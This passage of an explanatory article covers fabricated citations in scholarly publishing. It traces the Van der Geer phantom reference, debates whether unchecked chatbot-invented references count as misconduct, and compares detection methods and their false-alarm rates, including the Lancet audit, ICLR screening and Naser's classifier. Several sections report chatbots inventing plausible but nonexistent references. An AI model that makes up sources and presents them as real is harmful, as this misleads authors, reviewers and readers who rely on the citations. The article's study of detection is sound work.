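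The reference was to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000 in the *Journal of Science Communications*, volume 163, pages 51–59. Pieter Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, saw it in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal and wondered whether a former colleague named Van de Geer had written the article. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, describe how they traced the reference's origin.

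Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to cite a journal article. By October 2017, Web of Science, a large citation database, listed 398 publications that cited it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those were in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings.

Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar, found the likely explanation in a template for one of these conferences. The template was a complete sample paper, and authors were supposed to replace its text with their own. The Van der Geer reference was at the end as an example. Some authors apparently kept it as a model while typing their own references and then forgot to delete it. A few also left in the sample references for a book and a book chapter, which supports this explanation.

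Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers Procedia had published since 2009 contained the reference by mistake. But so many authors used the same template that even this small error rate produced hundreds of citations.

Harzing and Kroonenberg looked at the 20 most-cited papers that cited the Van der Geer reference and could open 12. Eight of these cited it for an unrelated statement, for instance in a chemistry or materials-science article. Forgetfulness does not explain why it seemed to support these claims. They suspect that numbered references, which hide the author and title from anyone reading the text, combined with a fault in typesetting software. Numbering alone could have this effect if the sample reference stays at the top of the list, because a "1" in the text meant for another source would then point to Van der Geer.

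Harzing's follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), reports that the total had passed 500. Harzing could read 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited the reference in 2018 and 2019, and again eight used it to support something unrelated. In six of the eight, it was number 1 in the bibliography.

At least one of the citations that Web of Science recorded did not exist either. The conference paper listed as the source did not cite Van der Geer in its text or bibliography, and Harzing and Kroonenberg could not explain the database entry.

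This fake reference is nearly identical everywhere it appears, so anyone who knows it can search for it, whereas chatbots keep producing new ones. Its details are also less consistent than those in a chatbot's fake. A real journal with almost the same name started in 2002, two years after the supposed article, and a volume number of 163 would be odd for a journal in this field. The fake Schleider reference has no such errors in its year and volume. But an author who didn't look up references could have published either one just as easily.

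### Whether the form of an error reveals its cause

Morley told Naddaf and Quill that the citation problems of 2025 are different in kind from those his team found before language models became widespread, and that this points to AI as a leading cause. The comparison of four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025 supports his claim for references to nonexistent works and references with mostly wrong author lists.

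Smaller errors are much weaker evidence of chatbot use. Bienz and colleagues often found misspelled names, missing authors and extra authors in the proceedings, and found wrong DOIs and arXiv links in both years. The table shows how similar errors can arise with or without a chatbot.

| Fault | Possible cause without a chatbot | Possible cause with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened title | A database cuts off the end | The model reproduces only the best-known part |
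| Missing author | A database record omits the name | The model leaves out a less familiar name |
| Another team's authors | Somebody copies the wrong line from a list | The model joins two references |
| Dead DOI | A typing error or misread character | The model makes up the last digits |
| Nonexistent work | A template or a false database entry | The model invents the work |

Weber-Boer told Naddaf and Quill that human and machine errors "can often overlap". Nature's journalists had trouble telling them apart in the 13 papers they left unclear. Some of these papers cited articles in regional, non-English journals, and others had references with mismatched details that a person could plausibly have caused. Text-recognition software can also misread a correct reference in a PDF and make it look wrong.

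Publishers can also blame AI too quickly. Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* retracted a February 2022 article that contained tortured phrases, such as "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure. Retraction Watch reports that the journal later corrected the retraction notice, apparently because someone had overlooked that such phrases predate chatbots.

Authors who cite a reference that a chatbot made up may not have used a chatbot themselves. A chatbot could have invented the fake jailbreaking paper, and a careful author who avoids AI could then have found it on Google Scholar. The rise in nonexistent works since 2022 is therefore weak evidence about how any particular author came to cite one. The date of the oldest known citation helps, because a fake that was already in print in 2019, like the one Tay traced, did not come from ChatGPT. An earlier database entry that the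 author could have copied also helps. The best evidence is usually the authors' own account, supported by drafts or chat records.

### Whether a fake reference is misconduct

US federal rules treat fabrication as research misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. Citing a reference that a chatbot made up, without checking it, could be reckless or an honest mistake, depending on what the author did. Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases.

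Bienz and colleagues argue that inserting invented references without verifying them amounts to fabrication, and they suggest that conferences could reject such papers without review. They cite the misconduct policies of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE. But as they summarize it, the ACM's definition of falsification covers *intentional* misrepresentation, so carelessness alone would not meet it. According to Li and Mei, Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in a comment published alongside the Lancet audit that authors are responsible for fabricated references, that inventing them is misconduct and that journals should retract the papers.

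In a 2026 article summarised by Naddaf and Quill, Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, argue that citing a nonexistent work in a review or a bibliometric study (a study of publications and citations) should count as misconduct if the references serve as data that directly support the findings. A systematic review that includes an invented trial contains fabricated evidence, whereas an invented reference in the opening paragraph of a laboratory study may not affect the results.

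This rule would leave out many cases, probably including the *PNAS* commentary, but it would cover reviews, where the Lancet audit found a higher rate of fabricated references than in research papers. Hosseini takes the remaining cases seriously too. He told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must publish a correction even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

Sakai and colleagues are more lenient. They oppose immediate penalties because an author can unknowingly copy a fake reference from a database, and they note that the conferences accepted the affected papers for their substantive contributions. When a paper has only a few fake references, they think asking for a correction is often enough. They also want authors to have checking tools before they submit.

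The database examples from Sakai and colleagues show that a fake reference does not prove AI use or intent, but they do not show how often authors copy fakes this way. Copying is also only a partial excuse because, as Sakai and colleagues point out, these authors had not consulted the original source. Anyone who tried to open the 2024 jailbreaking paper would have found nothing to read.

Asking authors to produce the cited work and explain how the reference got into the manuscript is a better test than the form of the error. They can usually produce the real article if software garbled a genuine reference, but not if a chatbot invented it. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and deputy editor in which at least nine of the 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that Taylor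 & Francis asked the three for more details, and retracted the editorial in November when their answers did not resolve the problem.

Explaining fake references does not always prevent serious consequences, which can also affect senior co-authors. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong because AI had made up some of its references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, which said it would follow its disciplinary procedures. Li and Mei report that the corresponding author, a professor, had asked for the retraction and stepped down as an associate dean.

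Such outcomes are rare. When the Lancet audit appeared, journals had corrected or retracted about 45 (1.6%) of the 2,810 papers in which it had found fabricated references.

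## How to check whether a reference is real

A reader can check one reference by hand in a few minutes. Publishers and researchers who have to check thousands use software, which flags many genuine references along with the fake ones.

### The three places Nature looked

Nature's journalists looked for each doubtful work in up to three places, according to a flowchart in Naddaf and Quill's feature. They followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, then the archives of the journal named in the reference. They called a reference invalid only if they found the work in none of these places.

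| Check | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link or DOI | The reference is genuine if the page shows the cited title and authors | A fake whose DOI opens some other article, if the checker doesn't read the page |
| Web search | The work exists, even if the reference gives the wrong DOI or journal | A fake that has its own database entry, or a real title with the wrong authors |
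| Journal archives | No such article appeared in the volume and issue given | A real article that appeared in another journal |

Checking the DOI is quickest, but a fake reference can have another article's DOI, as many did in Linardon and colleagues' experiment, and a real reference can have a DOI that doesn't work. If the DOI didn't lead to the cited work, the journalists went on to search the web.

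Some genuine references, such as the one to the paper on hospice families, name the wrong journal. Searching the web before opening the journal keeps a reader from mistaking them for fakes.

A title can turn up in a search even when the work doesn't exist. The nonexistent jailbreaking paper has a Google Scholar entry, so a checker has to open the document itself. The journalists' procedure also tests only whether a work exists, and a reference to a real work can still have the wrong journal and DOI. In Cabanac's case, a search for the title cited in the dental paper brings up the 2021 preprint, so the procedure would probably have passed the reference that opens the journalists' feature.

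The best way to detect an invented article in a real journal is to check the journal's archives. For example, the contents list for volume 18 shows other articles on the pages cited in the fake Schleider reference. But archives may be closed, incomplete or in a language the checker can't read. The flowchart has a separate outcome for archives the journalists couldn't check.

### How software compares titles

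Most checking programs start by looking for the cited title in a database. They can't insist on an exact match, because genuine references contain typing errors and PDFs garble text. Many therefore score the similarity of two titles, as Sakai and colleagues' software did:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer title

The edit distance between two titles is the smallest number of characters you have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Identical titles have a similarity score of 1.

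Suppose a database contains a real paper called "Heart disease in male patients", and a chatbot makes up one called "Heart disease in female patients". The titles differ by one word. Adding the letters "fe" turns the real title into the fake one, so the edit distance is 2. The longer title has 32 characters, including spaces:

similarity = 1 − 2 ÷ 32 = 0.94

The program then needs a threshold below which it flags the reference. The table compares the fake with two genuine references to the real paper.

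| Title in the reference | What happened | Similarity | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease in female patients | A chatbot made it up | 0.94 | Accepts | Flags |
| Heart disease in male pa- tients | A line break in the PDF added a hyphen and a space | 0.94 | Accepts | Flags |
| Heart disease in male patients: a review | The database left out the subtitle | 0.75 | Flags | Flags |

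The stricter threshold catches the fake but also flags the reference with the stray hyphen. Since the two have the same score, no threshold can separate them. The reference with the subtitle scores lower than the fake, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the fake.

Programs can remove hyphens and ignore subtitles before comparing, which solves these two cases. Counting shared words instead of characters also helps, since the two titles share only four of their six distinct words, for a score of 0.67. But a program that adds points for other details may still accept the fake. Under Naser's scoring system, the right authors and year would raise its score to exactly 80, the pass mark.

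Language models also have trouble with faulty references that are almost correct. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 models without search tools on 1,119 bibliography entries, some genuine and some faulty. The models caught most crude fakes, such as entries with placeholder names or nonexistent journals. Nearly all did worst on two errors that a model can catch only if it knows the exact record: titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, and real papers listed with another paper's authors.

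### Sakai and colleagues' 2,950 flagged papers

Sakai and colleagues applied the formula, with a threshold of 0.9, to the 17,842 papers in their audit of computational-linguistics conferences. Their procedure had four stages:

1. Text-recognition software read the bibliographies, and a second program split each entry into title, authors and other details. This produced 741,656 references.
2. The researchers kept only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's main conferences, because good lists of those papers exist.
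3. Software looked for each title in the field's own archive, in arXiv and in two broader databases. It flagged 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers.
4. The researchers checked the flagged references by hand, using any link or page number first and then searching the web for the title.

They confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of the 2,950 papers, or one in ten. The confirmation rate depended heavily on how many references the software had flagged in a paper.

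| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

A paper with more flags has more chances to contain a fake, but that explains only part of the increase. If every flag had the same 5% chance of being right, about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a fake, and about 36% of those with eight. The actual 77% suggests that fakes cluster in certain papers, while the software's errors are more scattered. Sakai and colleagues recommend looking more closely at any paper with three or four flags.

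The recommendation saves work but misses most of the confirmed papers. An editor who checked only papers with at least four flags would open 77 papers and find 59 of the 295 confirmed ones, or one in five. Two thirds of the 295 had just one or two flags. Somebody had to check 2,256 papers to find the 123 that had only one.

Even the 295 are a minimum, because the software accepted any reference with a real title and skipped works outside the chosen sources.

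### Why rare fakes cause so many false alarms

The software Sakai and colleagues used flagged fewer than six references in a thousand, but only one in ten of the flagged papers contained a fake. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when real references vastly outnumber fakes.

Imagine a tool that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine references. At Zhao and colleagues' estimated rate for PubMed Central, 27 in 10,000 references are fake. The tool would handle 10,000 such references like this:

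| | References | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 27 | 26 |
| Genuine | 9,973 | 499 |
| Total | 10,000 | 525 |

Only 26 of the 525 flags, about one in 20, would be right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of references that are fake, *d* is the proportion of fakes the tool catches and *f* is the proportion of genuine references it flags. If the same tool checked a chatbot's references, and a fifth of them were fake, 83% of its flags would be right. So most of a tool's flags can be right on a chatbot's output and wrong on published papers, even if *d* and *f* stay the same. For half its flags to be right in PubMed Central, the tool could wrongly flag at most about one in 390 genuine references.

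Kim and colleagues tested tools for detecting fake references, assuming that 2% of references were fake, close to the 1.91% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the Social Science Research Network. At that rate, most flags from the independent tools would be wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of them, caught fewer than half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 16% of genuine references, so about 10% of its flags would be right.

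GPT-5.1 caught 97% of fakes when it could search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of genuine references. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each of the three lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or its details contradict a record, and having a person check the remaining doubtful cases.

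They tried a version of this with their own program, which passed uncertain references to a language model. The combination caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged under 4% of genuine references. This is probably the best case, because they developed the program alongside the test. Even with these results, if 2% of references were fake, about two-thirds of those flagged would be genuine.

Free tools have similar trouble. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* describes a trial of five of them on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 71 were genuine and 33 were fake or had serious errors. RefChecker missed only one of the 33 but wrongly flagged 36 genuine references. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai and colleagues developed, flagged the fewest genuine references, 20, but missed 15 of the 33. Another tool flagged 53 genuine references, the most of the five. The sample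 is too small for exact rates, but an author who used any of these tools would have to recheck many genuine references.

### How the Lancet audit limited false alarms

Maxim Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the Lancet audit, because even a tiny error rate would produce huge numbers of them. Topaz's group dealt with the problem by requiring a reference to fail several tests, which CIDRAP describes:

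1. Software looked up the reference's DOI or PubMed number in PubMed and Crossref, which it could do for 97.1 million references.
2. It compared the record with the details in the bibliography and flagged clear mismatches.
3. A series of filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles. A language model did part of this work.
4. Software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The group counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was in none of them.

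This left 4,046 references flagged as fabricated in 2,810 papers. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that 91% of the flagged references really were fabricated. If that rate applies to the whole list, roughly 360 of the 4,046 are genuine. That is about one false alarm for every 270,000 references checked, far fewer than any of the tools above would produce.

The method raises few false alarms, but it misses fakes without a working identifier, and precision does not measure how many it misses. It is also unclear where the identifiers came from. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report argued that publishers' software, not the authors, probably added many of them by matching references to the nearest record. If so, the audit could catch some fakes only because that software had wrongly linked them to real papers.

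Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. The group behind the letter validated its system on 500 records. If all 500 were references the system had called fabricated, chance alone could move the 91% figure by about 2.5 percentage points either way.

The rise in fabricated references is more certain than the total. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A constant error rate in the software could not produce this tenfold rise.

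The audit also found fakes that reviewers had little chance of noticing. In a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references the audit could check were fabricated. All 18 fit the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists and had dates of 2023 or 2024.

### Screening submissions to ICLR

Conferences have to judge each paper individually, so they can't dismiss false alarms as statistical error. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) checked references for its 2026 meeting with software and several rounds of human review.

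Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that GPTZero first tried its tool on 300 submissions. The tool flagged 90 as containing at least one reference that seemed not to exist online, and people confirmed a fake in 50 of them. By GPTZero's own figures, the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references, and it produces more false positives as a result.

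The company then screened more than 700,000 references in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to check. Naddaf and Quill report that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. ICLR's programme chairs reported a "significant false positive rate" in their review of the process. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, checked the flagged references. The programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without further review, but authors could appeal.

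The chairs declined to tell Nature how many papers they rejected for this reason, but it was at most 779, because ICLR rejected that many of its 19,525 submissions without review for violations of all kinds. If the trial's rate of one in six held for all submissions, about 3,250 contained a fake reference. Withdrawals may explain part of the gap, since authors withdrew 5,042 submissions for various reasons. GPTZero may also have chosen 300 unusually suspicious papers or used a broader definition of a fake than the chairs did.

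The Association for Computational Linguistics also used software to flag references in papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting. Human experts confirmed that more than 100 of the papers cited works that did not exist, according to the association's statement.

### Why genuine references go missing

Some real works are missing from the databases that software searches, especially articles in regional journals, old reports and unpublished documents. Others are not academic works. When Zhao and colleagues removed these, the share of unmatched references fell from 4.9% to 2.33%.

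Translated titles also cause false alarms. Authors writing in English often translate the titles of foreign-language works they cite, and a translated title may not appear in any database. ICLR's chairs give this as an example of a real reference that their software flagged. The best remedy is to search for the original title or look for the article on the journal's site.

Formatting is a third cause, because journals arrange references differently and a program may mistake part of a journal's name for the title. Naddaf and Quill report such problems among the references that Nature's journalists found to be genuine. A missing DOI also makes matching harder. Checks can also miss fakes. In early tests by Sakai and colleagues, a widely used extraction program sometimes found only about 10 references in a bibliography of 50 that ran over several pages, so a fake among the other 40 would have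 gone unchecked.

New papers can look fake because they are new. When Kim and colleagues tested models on papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the genuine ones as fake, compared with 41% in the main test, where most papers were older. Databases also take time to add new publications.

A real reference can fail an automatic search. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report tried the Google Scholar links that *The Lancet* attached to the audit's own ten references, and two returned no results. The most likely explanation is that the automatic searches were badly worded, but a program might have flagged both references.

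For this reason, *Testing Our Foundations* had a second reviewer check any reference that still had no credible record before calling it hallucinated.

### Judging a reference by its text alone

Naser tried to detect fakes without looking anything up. He trained software on 69,557 references from ten language models, using 27 features of the text:

- **Title:** its length, capital letters, and whether it contains a colon, a question mark or a number.
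- **Authors:** how many there are, how long the list is, how varied the initials are, and whether it ends in "et al."
- **Year:** how recent it is, and whether it is missing, round or in the future.
- **Journal:** the length of its name, and whether the name is generic or contains "International".
- **DOI:** whether there is one, how long it is and whether its format is valid.

The best version of the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.876, which means it rates a randomly chosen hallucinated reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen verified one 87.6% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. When Naser tested the classifier on a model whose references it had not seen in training, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini.

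No single feature separates fake references from real ones well. The best one, publication year, has an AUC of only 0.619. On average, the references Naser classed as hallucinated were about a year newer than verified ones and listed fewer authors (1.81 compared with 2.07). Only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified references. The Schleider fake lists three authors, more than the average verified reference, so its author count makes it look genuine.

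The classifier may also have learned to detect something other than whether a work exists. Many of the references Naser classed as hallucinated were near misses that were probably real, so it learned partly to tell accurate references from careless ones. Its most useful features describe authors and year, which also earned points in Naser's matching score. Some of the verified references probably came from the lists of papers that Naser gave the models, so the classifier could also have recognized them by the format of those lists.

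Naser suggests using the classifier to flag likely fakes before any database search. It classified 79% of references correctly, compared with 58% for calling every reference real. That is not nearly accurate enough for published papers. If it wrongly flagged one genuine reference in five, it would flag eight in a bibliography of 40 genuine references. Journals also have their own rules about when to write "et al.", so a feature that helps identify fakes in a chatbot's answers may be useless for published papers.

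A few fakes are easy to spot. The commenter who found at least nine apparent fakes in a materials-science article searched for references that listed both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith" as authors, and found more than 300 other suspicious articles the same way. For most fakes, Naser's results suggest that the visible differences from real references are small averages across thousands of entries, which software can measure but a reader can't see in a single entry.
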